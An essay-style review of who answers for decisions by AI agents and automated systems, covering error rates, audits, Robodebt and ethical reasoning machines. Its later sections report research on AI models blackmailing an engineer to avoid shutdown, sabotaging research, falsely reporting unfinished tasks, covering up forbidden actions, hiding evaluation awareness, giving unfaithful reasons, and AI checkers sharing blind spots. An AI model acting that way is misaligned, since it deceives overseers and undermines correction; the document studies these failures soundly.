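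Baum and colleagues also warn that written instructions, logs and records of revision can create an illusion of control. A company could produce all of them to satisfy a regulator without changing anything its agents do. Their proposal doesn't rule this out, but they think the pretence is easier to recognise if the instructions must express reasons, someone must compare them with the agent's conduct over many actions, and the deployer must answer for harm regardless of her paperwork. Instructions that never change would be another warning sign. An agent that deals with thousands of people ought to reveal something its deployer had not thought of, so if a year of inspections leads to no revisions, probably nobody was looking carefully.

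Although their proposal lets machines act alone, Baum and colleagues argue that people should not deploy a high-risk system until it can meet their three demands, and they think current systems probably fall short. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Such false reports are especially damaging here because anyone who inspects an agent's work depends partly on the agent's own account of it. Baum and colleagues therefore agree with those who keep the old standard that some machines should stay switched off.

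### The person who never judged

A person can formally meet the conditions for control without having made up her mind about anything. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) describes a recruiter whose firm uses AI to rank applicants. Engineers trained the system on old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off each decision. But she has never considered what a high performer is, or whether the firm's past managers had the right idea of one. Walton, an independent researcher who runs an AI company, concludes that the recruiter has control over the decision but did not author it.

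Like Engin and colleagues, Walton expects the problem to get worse as systems improve. He compares it with the Challenger disaster. Before the disaster, a part of the space shuttle had repeatedly performed outside its tested limits without causing an accident, and engineers came to treat each safe return as evidence that the limit did not matter.

The objection is weaker against Baum and colleagues' proposal than against naming a responsible person, because the group head has to write down her reasons. But she may not write many, since Baum and colleagues expect much of the content to come from her role and allow that the supplier might provide default instructions. If she accepts these without reading them, she is in the same position as the recruiter. The proposal answers the objection if she has made the choices on which sensible people would differ, such as how many meetings with a collaborator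 to give up for meetings with a student.

Strict answerability applies even if the recruiter never exercised her judgement, because she had the opportunity to do so. Walton thinks that holding people responsible for judgements they never exercised comes close to scapegoating them. Both views seem right about different people. The manager who bought the hiring system could have asked what it meant by a high performer, so it is fair to demand an answer from him. But if the recruiter had no say in the definition and no time to question it, Walton's complaint is justified, even if she signed the forms.

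### Rehearsing a weapon's decisions

Military commanders have an especially strong reason to decide in advance, because some weapons must act within seconds. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system they will be unable to supervise. The idea is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

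The directive would describe what the system can do, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions the commander authorises, and her goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between her and the manufacturer, and require the system to keep records for later review. Much of this resembles Baum and colleagues' instructions. Devitt's most distinctive idea is that the commander should prepare to sign the directive by practising with the system in simulation, at a speed that suits human thought. Engineers would slow down the simulation for a system that reacts to cyberattacks, and speed it up for a submarine that spends weeks watching an empty sea, since people lose concentration when nothing happens.

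Suppose a ship's gun takes five seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. Slowed by a factor of sixty, the encounter lasts five minutes, giving the captain time to consider what the gun has detected and what she would want it to do. She could work through a hundred encounters in a little over eight hours. She would then know how the gun behaves much better than someone who had only read the manual, and would have something like the trained judgement of Klein's fire commanders.

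Devitt acknowledges substantial evidence that advance care directives, the medical model for the proposal, fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses take unexpected turns and patients can rarely discuss every possibility in enough depth. Devitt hopes that autonomous systems will be easier to plan for, since people can restrict what they do and a machine will not later revise the agreement. But an enemy who learns what a weapon will attack can disguise himself as something else, a problem that doesn't arise with illness. The simulations also include only what their designers thought of, which was Wiener's worry about war games.

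The two kinds of directive also differ in whom they affect. A patient's wishes get much of their authority from the fact that she is deciding what happens to her own body, while a commander decides what happens to other people, who have agreed to nothing. The commander's directive can show that she thought carefully and that she is accountable, but it cannot justify the killing the way a patient's refusal justifies turning off a ventilator. Devitt does not claim that it can, takes no position on which uses of such weapons are acceptable, and argues only that any acceptable use should have a directive behind it.

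Courts and doctors give more weight to a medical directive if the patient understood her options and discussed them at length with experts than if she mentioned her wishes once. By the same standard, a commander's signature after a ten-minute briefing should count for little. Devitt adds that a commander whose advisers gave her only part of the information has not really made the decision herself.

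### Checking legal rules as the agent acts

The instructions a person writes for her own agent do not show outsiders whom to hold liable for it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technology does not identify that person either. Software can confirm that an agent is genuine and has permission to open a database, but it cannot confirm who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone had the authority to send it. When something goes wrong, courts have to work this out slowly afterwards.

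Blycha and colleagues would require people to register AI agents, as they do cars, and to link each agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would also carry what they call smart legal instruments, which are contracts and similar documents that a computer can check whenever the agent acts. These could take account of the law in force at that moment, so a change in the law would affect the agent's next action without anyone rewriting its instructions. The responsible person could revoke an agent's authority altogether.

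Such checks would run at the agent's speed, which no human supervisor could match. They should work well for exact rules. If a company forbids its agent to spend more than £5,000 without approval, a computer can block a payment of £5,001. Many legal rules are less exact, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which depends on the circumstances. A program that decides what was reasonable is making the kind of judgement that Engin and colleagues want to keep for people. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design is limited by drafting and by participants who stay outside it. A fraudster has little reason to register his agent, so the scheme would work best if banks and other companies refused to deal with unregistered agents.

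Checking each act separately also doesn't, by itself, prevent harm that builds up over many acts. Each of the Secretary Agent's refusals would pass, since no law entitles a student to a particular half-hour. The computer could keep a running total and stop the agent when the total reached a limit, as trading systems do when a firm's losses grow too large. But someone would first have to decide what to count, and the group head had not thought to do that.

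Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the law should make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes, regardless of fault. They warn that such a rule would discourage companies from using agents unless they could manage and insure the risk. Strict moral answerability does not settle that legal question. The group head owes her collaborator an explanation for the leaked draft, but whether she also owes him money is a matter for the law.

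## The proposal to judge the whole record instead of each decision

A system that makes millions of decisions will get some wrong, however well people write its instructions. Its operators can often predict roughly how many, sometimes quite precisely, but not which ones. Some legal scholars conclude that at this scale, the operators should be held responsible for the system's record as a whole. The operators have to choose how many mistakes to accept, which kinds to prefer, how to look for them and how to correct them.

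This view keeps the ordinary conditions of responsibility and applies them to a different act. A manager who sets the threshold at which a system refuses a loan can weigh the reasons for it, could have chosen a different one, and can justify the choice to others, even if she never sees an application.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) develops this view for social media companies. Facebook acted against more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, over a million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. Douek argues that even moderators with unlimited time would make a great many mistakes at that volume.

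In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Its automated filters then hampered volunteers sewing masks for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Critics can find both kinds of mistake under any rule enforced on this scale, so an example of either doesn't show that the company chose badly. With a given technology, a company can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Douek would therefore ask whether Facebook should have blocked some volunteers to stop most scammers quickly, or let some scammers through to spare the volunteers.

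The choice between errors remains even when everyone agrees about the harm. Cloudflare, an internet services company, offers customers a tool that compares uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse. If the tool requires a very close match, it misses some abuse images. If it allows a loose match, it flags innocent pictures, and the false reports take up investigators' time. Cloudflare let each customer choose its own setting. Lawmakers also choose between errors, usually without admitting it, when they give companies very little time to remove illegal posts. Companies can meet such deadlines only by removing too much.

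Douek recognises that companies could excuse their failures by saying that errors are inevitable. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia's page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake, but users had reported the militia's event 455 times, 66% of all event reports that day. Missing one page might be bad luck, but a company that overlooks two-thirds of a day's event reports has a faulty system for handling them. Outsiders could see this only because they learned the total. Douek therefore wants companies to disclose much more about their error rates, and accepts that some activities, perhaps including live video, may produce errors too harmful to tolerate.

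### What a mistake costs

An error rate counts every mistake equally, though some do far more harm than others. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) examined this problem in American disability benefits, where officials decided more than a million claims a year long before AI. The average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. On those figures, it might seem worth spending another $300 on each claim to get one more in a hundred right.

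Mashaw rejects this calculation because a wrong payment moves $30,000 from taxpayers to a claimant without destroying it. The loss to society depends on how badly the claimant needed the money. Refusing someone who is gravely ill does great harm. Much less is at stake with a 55-year-old who has high blood pressure and a bad back, whom sensible officials might classify either way. Two systems that are each wrong 1% of the time may therefore do very different amounts of harm, so an agency should concentrate on clear mistakes, even if there are fewer of them.

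Mashaw also weighs the harm done by errors against the delay caused by looking for them. In an example with invented figures, the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and would prevent an extra 1,000 errors by checking a sample of decisions before they take effect rather than afterwards. If benefits last 60 months on average, this would prevent 60,000 months of wrong payments or refusals. Holding up 5% of claims for three months would cause 15,000 months of delay. Early checks are worthwhile unless a month of delay does at least four times as much harm as a month of error. Mashaw suspects that the agency actually preferred late checks because the people affected had already waited a long time for a hearing, and it seemed unfair to make them wait longer for everyone else's benefit.

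Soon after the US Supreme Court strengthened welfare recipients' right to a hearing in 1970, Mashaw argued that fair hearings would not be enough to make decisions accurate. As The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) recounts, he urged agencies to adopt quality assurance as well. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested one such programme with data on more than 500,000 cases. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had picked draft decisions at random for an elite group of lawyers to check and correct. The programme was meant to reduce successful court challenges, but the checked decisions fared no better than the others. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to give Congress an appearance of accuracy.

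This result does not refute Mashaw, who wanted checks that work. But it means an organisation cannot meet its responsibility for an error rate just by having a quality department. It has to show that the department's work changes the results. Picking cases at random, as the Board did, lets outsiders test this.

### What auditors can find

Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100,000 errors a day. Its managers can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. The number of cases they need is

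*n* = *z*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*) / *E*<sup>2</sup>

where *p* is the error rate they expect, *E* is the margin of error they will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this gives 1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001<sup>2</sup>, or about 38,000 cases. In about 95% of such samples, the estimate would be within 0.1 points of the true rate.

At ten minutes a case, one person would need a little over three working years to check the sample and more than 800 to check all 10 million. The sample would hardly need to grow if the system made a billion decisions a day instead. Auditors can therefore keep up with a machine that makes too many decisions for anyone to review one by one.

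However, they would find only about 380 of the 100,000 people wronged that day. The rest would be no better off, although the managers would now know roughly how many there were.

An accurate overall error rate can also hide a very high error rate in a small group. Suppose the system gets half of its decisions wrong for 10,000 people with an unusual kind of employment contract. This adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, less than the margin of error. The sample would include about 38 of these people, about 19 of them with wrong decisions. Auditors would notice the problem if they sorted the cases by type of contract, but not if they looked only at the total. The head of the research group missed her Secretary Agent's pattern of refusals for the same reason.

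Auditors must also be able to recognise a wrong decision. If they mistakenly find fault with one correct decision in a hundred, they will report an error rate of about 2% when the true rate is 1%. A larger sample would not help, because they would misjudge correct decisions at the same rate.

### Reasons for each person

A low error rate may justify using a system, but it does not explain why a particular person was refused. Mashaw saw this conflict in proposals to decide disability claims with a grid of age, education, work experience and physical capacity. A grid makes decisions much more consistent, but a claimant might win or lose because she is 45 rather than 44. Mashaw thought this was tolerable in borderline cases, where either answer would be acceptable, but conceded that it goes against the ideal of considering each person individually.

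The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanation because they need to be able to advocate for themselves with institutions they cannot easily avoid, such as employers, banks and welfare offices. They need to know what rules an institution applies so that they can plan their lives, and how it applied those rules to them so that they can object to a mistake. Someone who is refused a loan and told only that the bank is right 99% of the time can do neither.

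Citron makes the legal case in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes away certain benefits, but Citron found that automation had made both less useful. Benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Programmers had changed rules, often unintentionally, when translating them into code. Hearing officials tended to presume the computer was right.

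Courts decide how much procedure a person should get partly by weighing its cost against its benefit, which works badly for errors in software. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault in the program, and a claimant has $2,000 at stake. The expert is not worth hiring for her case alone, but would be if the same fault had affected 1,000 people with that much at stake, because the total would be $2 million. Citron starts from individual rights but ends up close to Mashaw, proposing that quality control by the agency should partly replace hearings that automation has made ineffective.

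European law gives individuals more ways to challenge a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions, and even where an exception applies, it usually lets people give their point of view, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the bank relies on it heavily, even though the bank decides on the loan. A company therefore cannot avoid the article simply by having an employee follow the score.

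In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the customer's interest against the company's.

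### Whether records and appeals are enough

People who favour judging the whole record can reply that their approach is compatible with justice for individuals. A company could log each decision, explain it to the person affected and let her appeal. Whether this helps her depends on what the explanation contains.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish explanations that help people get a different result from those that help them show the first result was wrong. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have lent to her if she had earned £3,000 more. This may help her next time, but it gives her no grounds for an appeal. Even an explanation that sounds absurd, such as that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, shows at most that the model is wrong about some applicants like her, though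 perhaps not about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the bank's own standards. An applicant might show one kind, that the bank had the wrong information about her, such as another person's court record. Another is relevant information that the model never considered, much as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay.

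The last kind of evidence is disagreement about her among equally good models. Suppose the bank could have built 100 models that predict repayment about equally well, and 60 would lead it to refuse her and 40 to lend. At least 40 of the models are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. This does not mean her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because that figure applies to a model picked at random, and the bank has already picked one that led it to refuse her. But the bank can hardly say the evidence settled her case when it could as reasonably have used a model that led it to lend.

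Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already have a legal right to all this evidence. They accept that supplying it would be expensive, and suggest that a company that cannot afford it should perhaps not automate the decision. They also assume that both sides want an accurate answer, which may not be true of a company that profits from its mistakes.

Records raise a similar problem. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) defines a record as sufficient only if it is true and a reader can use it to explain a decision, see its limits, work it out again (or see why nobody can) and challenge it. Brandes, an independent researcher, turns this definition into ten questions and applies them to the public database in which online platforms report their reasons for removing posts under the EU's Digital Services Act. The database's format covers four of the questions in full and two in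 part. Among other things, it leaves out how to challenge the decision. In 18 of 25 real statements, each from a different platform, no free text explained why the post broke the rule.

This is a small sample, which a language model coded and Brandes checked. The law also requires platforms to tell users how to challenge a removal, so the users may know more than the database shows. But Brandes makes a more general point that does not depend on the sample, which is that software can check whether a record is complete but not whether it is true. A false record would pass all of his checks. (Whether an AI system's own account of its reasons is true is a separate question.)

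Even with good records, appeals leave most mistakes in place if few people appeal. If one in twenty of the people wronged each day in the hypothetical system appealed, along with one in a thousand of everyone else, there would be 5,000 justified appeals and 9,900 unjustified ones. At an hour each, reviewing them would take nearly 2,500 reviewers working six hours a day, and 95,000 people would still have a wrong decision against them.

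The outcome may also depend on who hears the appeal. *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (Greenberg, 1984) is a hostile review by a judge who heard disability appeals. He reports that some of his colleagues reversed 10% of the decisions before them and others 90%. He suspected that politicians tolerated frequent reversals because the reversals satisfied the people angry enough to appeal, while others accepted their refusals. He still wanted better hearings with binding precedents, and thought Mashaw trusted officials far too much.

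In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek calls reliance on individual review "accountability theatre" and wants regulators to examine the decisions companies make before any particular case arises. Kate Klonick objects in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that this makes individual appeals look like an alternative to reforming the whole system, when they are part of that system. She adds that audits and annual reports can be theatre too, because people who know they are being watched may get better at hiding what they do. The veterans' programme supports Klonick on this point.

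Klonick seems right that the two belong together, provided someone uses the appeals to find faults that affect other people. If 300 of the people with unusual employment contracts appeal, a company can correct 300 decisions, or it can find the fault and correct all 5,000. Mashaw suggested in 1980 that an independent body hear complaints about how a benefits system works, rather than about individual refusals, and tell agencies what to change.

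### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tests both views, because the government ignored both the evidence it could have found in the whole record and what individuals told it. The scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with averaged figures from tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting that she had no income. Averaging would assign her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe the government money.

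*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, perhaps because it counts them differently.

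A small audit could have exposed the problem in the first months. Officials who didn't know how many debts were wrong could have set *p* to 0.5 in the formula, which gives the largest sample. To estimate the share of wrong debts to within five percentage points, they would have needed to check only about 385 debts against people's actual fortnightly pay. Individual complaints worked much more slowly. According to the catalogue summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying solely on averaged income until November 2019.

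People also struggled to prove that they owed nothing. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a notice in 2016 might have needed payslips from more than five years earlier. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, that person had to find the evidence even though it was the government that had the wrong information.

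But auditors would have caught the error only if they had used the right standard. If they had checked whether the computer had averaged each person's income correctly, they would have found almost no mistakes. The fault was in the rule, and the woman in the example could have seen it at once because she knew when she had worked. Even a high error rate might not have persuaded anyone to act. The New Daily (2023) reports that the royal commission heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

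In late 2019 the Federal Court did what the officials had not and found the scheme unlawful, in a case that one recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought over her own debt. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging. This also helped people who had never complained, who would have been left out if the government had corrected only the debts that people challenged.

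The royal commission then asked who had designed the scheme and how they had dealt with warnings and complaints. It did not have to find an official behind each notice. A sealed chapter of its report recommended investigations into politicians and public servants. Canberra Daily reports that the chapter became public nearly two and a half years later, when the investigations were complete. By then, about a decade had passed since the first notices.

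## The proposal to let machines weigh and give reasons themselves

For years, the computers behind Robodebt averaged people's incomes with no way of detecting that the results were unfair. An official doing the same sums by hand might have stopped to consider whether they were fair. Some philosophers and engineers want machines to weigh such questions themselves, at machine speed. The second step of the argument from human pace would then fail, because weighing reasons would no longer take a person's time.

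A machine that weighs and gives reasons itself would have to judge well in situations its makers never imagined, and the reasons it gave would have to be the ones it based its decision on. Even if it met both conditions, people would have to decide whether its judgment should be final.

### Robots that checked their options

Engineers built modest versions of this idea long before language models could discuss ethics. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys the main ones. Ronald Arkin's group designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. When the weapon's planning software proposed lethal force, the governor intercepted the command, put the evidence into logical form and checked it against prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any strike that broke a rule. Otherwise it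 searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with little harm to civilians.

Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could already identify its targets accurately, and supplied that information at the start of each case study. The governor therefore did not have to identify targets, which is often the hardest part of the decision. If the sensors mislabeled a farmer as a combatant, the governor could reason correctly from that label and still allow the weapon to kill him.

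Alan Winfield's group in Bristol gave its robots a "consequence engine" that simulated the results of each action open to the robot, including where the people nearby were heading, and scored the outcomes by how close they brought anyone to danger. The robot could then leave its own task to head off someone who was about to walk into a hole. Such deliberation takes time, even if machines need less of it than people do. *New Scientist* reported in 2014 that when two "humans", played by other robots, approached the hole at once, the rescuer took so long to choose between them in 14 of 33 trials that both fell in.

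ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft, deliberated only in emergencies. In normal flight it followed procedures that engineers were supposed to have tested beforehand. In an emergency, a planner proposed several courses of action and marked each with the principles it would violate, such as the rules of the air or the duty not to hit people. ETHAN then chose the least bad one according to a fixed ranking. Because the ranking was explicit, ETHAN's designers could prove that the aircraft would violate a principle only if every other available plan was worse.

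The ranking also explained the aircraft's choice, since an investigator could read the rules that had produced it. But people had to list every relevant consideration in advance. Simulation can predict a collision, but Dennis and Fisher point out that it is little use for judging whether a robot is overriding someone's free will. Language models can take account of considerations that nobody listed, but engineers then have no guarantee that a model's explanation matches the cause of its choice.

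### Deliberating first and acting later

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes using two kinds of machine. The first would deliberate slowly, constructing arguments from several ethical theories, throwing out any that fell below a universal moral minimum, and weighing the rest against one another in light of local customs. It would then train faster models to reach similar decisions without going through the arguments. Yaacov offers this as a conceptual design, with no working system to test.

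Yaacov's example is a care-home robot whose patient, Mr Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment and is fighting off essential treatment, which endangers him and the people around him. Heavy sedation would prevent injuries but might damage him psychologically and take away his dignity. Leaving him alone would respect his autonomy but not keep him safe. The robot gives him just enough sedative to ease his distress, guides him without force and keeps reassuring him. Yaacov argues that a machine can find this mixed response only if it uses the theories to correct one another. He criticises earlier designs that considered several theories but used only one to decide each case.

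A fast model trained in this way would resemble Klein's fire commanders, who acted within seconds on judgement that had taken decades to acquire. It might also share their weakness in situations unlike any they had seen before, such as the one at the oil pumping station. Yaacov's own objection to systems that apply weights learned in advance supports this worry. He argues that deliberation often changes how one understands a situation, and the old weights may then no longer apply.

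Suppose Mr Johnson is resisting because the same drug made him violently ill last week. Slow deliberation might include asking why he is refusing. A fast model that had learned how to handle resisting patients would apply what it had learned without asking. Yaacov wants deep reflection whenever time allows, but a case has to be recognized as unusual before it is handed to the slower system, and that recognition has to happen at the fast model's speed.

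### Whether trained values carry over

Researchers can test how well a model's trained values hold up in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, models learned that an engineer who was about to shut them down was having an affair, and some blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime when given the opportunity.

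| Training material | Amount (millions of tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resists very similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The AI in the second and third rows does the right thing every time. In the third, it also explains itself in ethical terms, and the model seems to have learned far more from this combination than from the good conduct alone.

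The last row is better evidence that values can carry over, because no AI in that training material faces temptation. Instead, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks an AI for advice, and the AI answers thoughtfully. A model trained on these conversations behaved well when it faced temptation itself, and did better on a broad audit than models trained on imitations of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution" (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate went back up to 19%.

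In December 2026, however, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, gave a gloomier assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but the team has investigated real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

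The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on the test did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The researchers' successes concern a few kinds of temptation, mostly in small and medium-sized models, and they say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm. Teaching reasons seems to help values generalize further than teaching conduct does, but nobody yet knows how far.

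Good behaviour may also conceal which values a model has learned. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models were trained on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then given identical alignment training. They ended up with different values, so the same examples of good conduct were evidently compatible with both sets. Kutasov and colleagues found that models asked about their beliefs answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", which suggests that a model can learn to describe a character without fully adopting it.

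Developers have had more success with faults they can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of these faults already had a public benchmark, while no one had a benchmark for a secretary that gradually stops seeing students.

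### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An unfamiliar situation tests a model's values only if the model does not recognise it as a test. To look for such recognition, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the original activity. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which it apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so they checked these findings by other methods.

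Other researchers give a model a reason to choose an answer and check whether it acknowledges that reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they looked for the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

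Undisclosed influences can matter to people who want advice. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. An investor who read only the forecast and the arguments for it could not tell that mentioning Anthropic had lowered the figure.

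Moral questions are harder to study because there is often no agreed answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, therefore compared the reasoning a model writes before its verdict with the justification it writes afterward. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas in which neither option was clearly right. Another model classified each argument, for example as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and posed the critical questions that apply to that kind of argument. Two models then graded the answers.

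Henselmans and colleagues found that, for every model they could compare, the main argument in the justification was of a different kind from the main argument in the reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The models also defended their reasoning better than their justifications. A judge may reach a decision by comparing cases and then justify it by a rule, so giving a different argument isn't necessarily dishonest. Some of the difference may also come from mistakes by the single model that classified the arguments. For two leading models, the researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

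Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve, because a model that does not need to write out its steps can leave more of them out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

People are unreliable about their own reasons too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

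Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of cases. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it also affects moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of the statements that people had just agreed or disagreed with in a survey, and 69% accepted at least one of two reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

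If responsibility required accurate knowledge of one's own reasons, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Huckleberry Finn misdescribed his reasons, and the fire officer with the "sixth sense" could not give his at all. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, responsibility depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons, and this is easier to test in a machine. A bank can rerun a model's loan refusal many times with the applicant's surname changed, which it cannot do with an official's past decision.

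Machines are worse than people in another respect, because copies of one model largely share their blind spots. An applicant whom one official treats unfairly may do better with another, whose blind spots are different. But if a model were biased towards its maker's shares, the bias would affect every investor who asked it for advice, and a false explanation would mislead all of them in the same way. A false explanation would also defeat the purpose of a right to explanation, because refuting a reason that played no part in a decision does not show that the decision was wrong.

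People can sometimes check a model's conclusion without trusting its account of how it got there. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of someone reviewing a conference timetable that a model says has no clashes. She picks requirements at random, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and checks the timetable against each. If the timetable violates 20 of 200 requirements, each check has a 10% chance of finding a violation, and 29 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however persuasive the model is.

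More checks also give her more chances to make a mistake. If she wrongly sees a clash in 1% of checks, she will reject about a quarter of good timetables when she makes 29 checks on each. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate how long a review should be to keep both kinds of error acceptably low. Their method applies only to claims that are definitely true or false. She could use it to establish that Mr Johnson had a bad reaction to the drug, but not to decide how much his refusal should count.

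### Machines that check machines

People cannot check everything at machine speed, so developers often have other AI systems do the checking. How much a second checker helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. If each misses a tenth of bad decisions for unrelated reasons, only one bad decision in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same ones, one in ten still gets through, as it would with a single checker.

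Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges mostly agree with people's preferences, but are also swayed by an answer's position and length, and favour answers they wrote themselves. A second copy of the same judge would probably share these biases, and might be too lenient when checking the first copy's decisions.

Checkers might also pick up mistakes or bad habits from one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two checkers wrongly approves 2% of bad decisions. If they err independently, both will approve the same 4 of every 10,000 bad decisions. If the second can see the first's verdicts and therefore approves half of the bad decisions that the first approved, both will approve the same 100. That would be a good reason to hide their verdicts from one another. Using models from different companies might also help, though perhaps less if they were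 all trained on much the same text.

### Good reasoning and the right to decide

Even if engineers solve all these problems and build a machine that reasons well, reports its reasons truthfully and has independent checkers, the machine might still have no right to decide. Similarly, a lawyer in the public gallery may see the correct verdict before the judge does, but she has no authority to deliver it.

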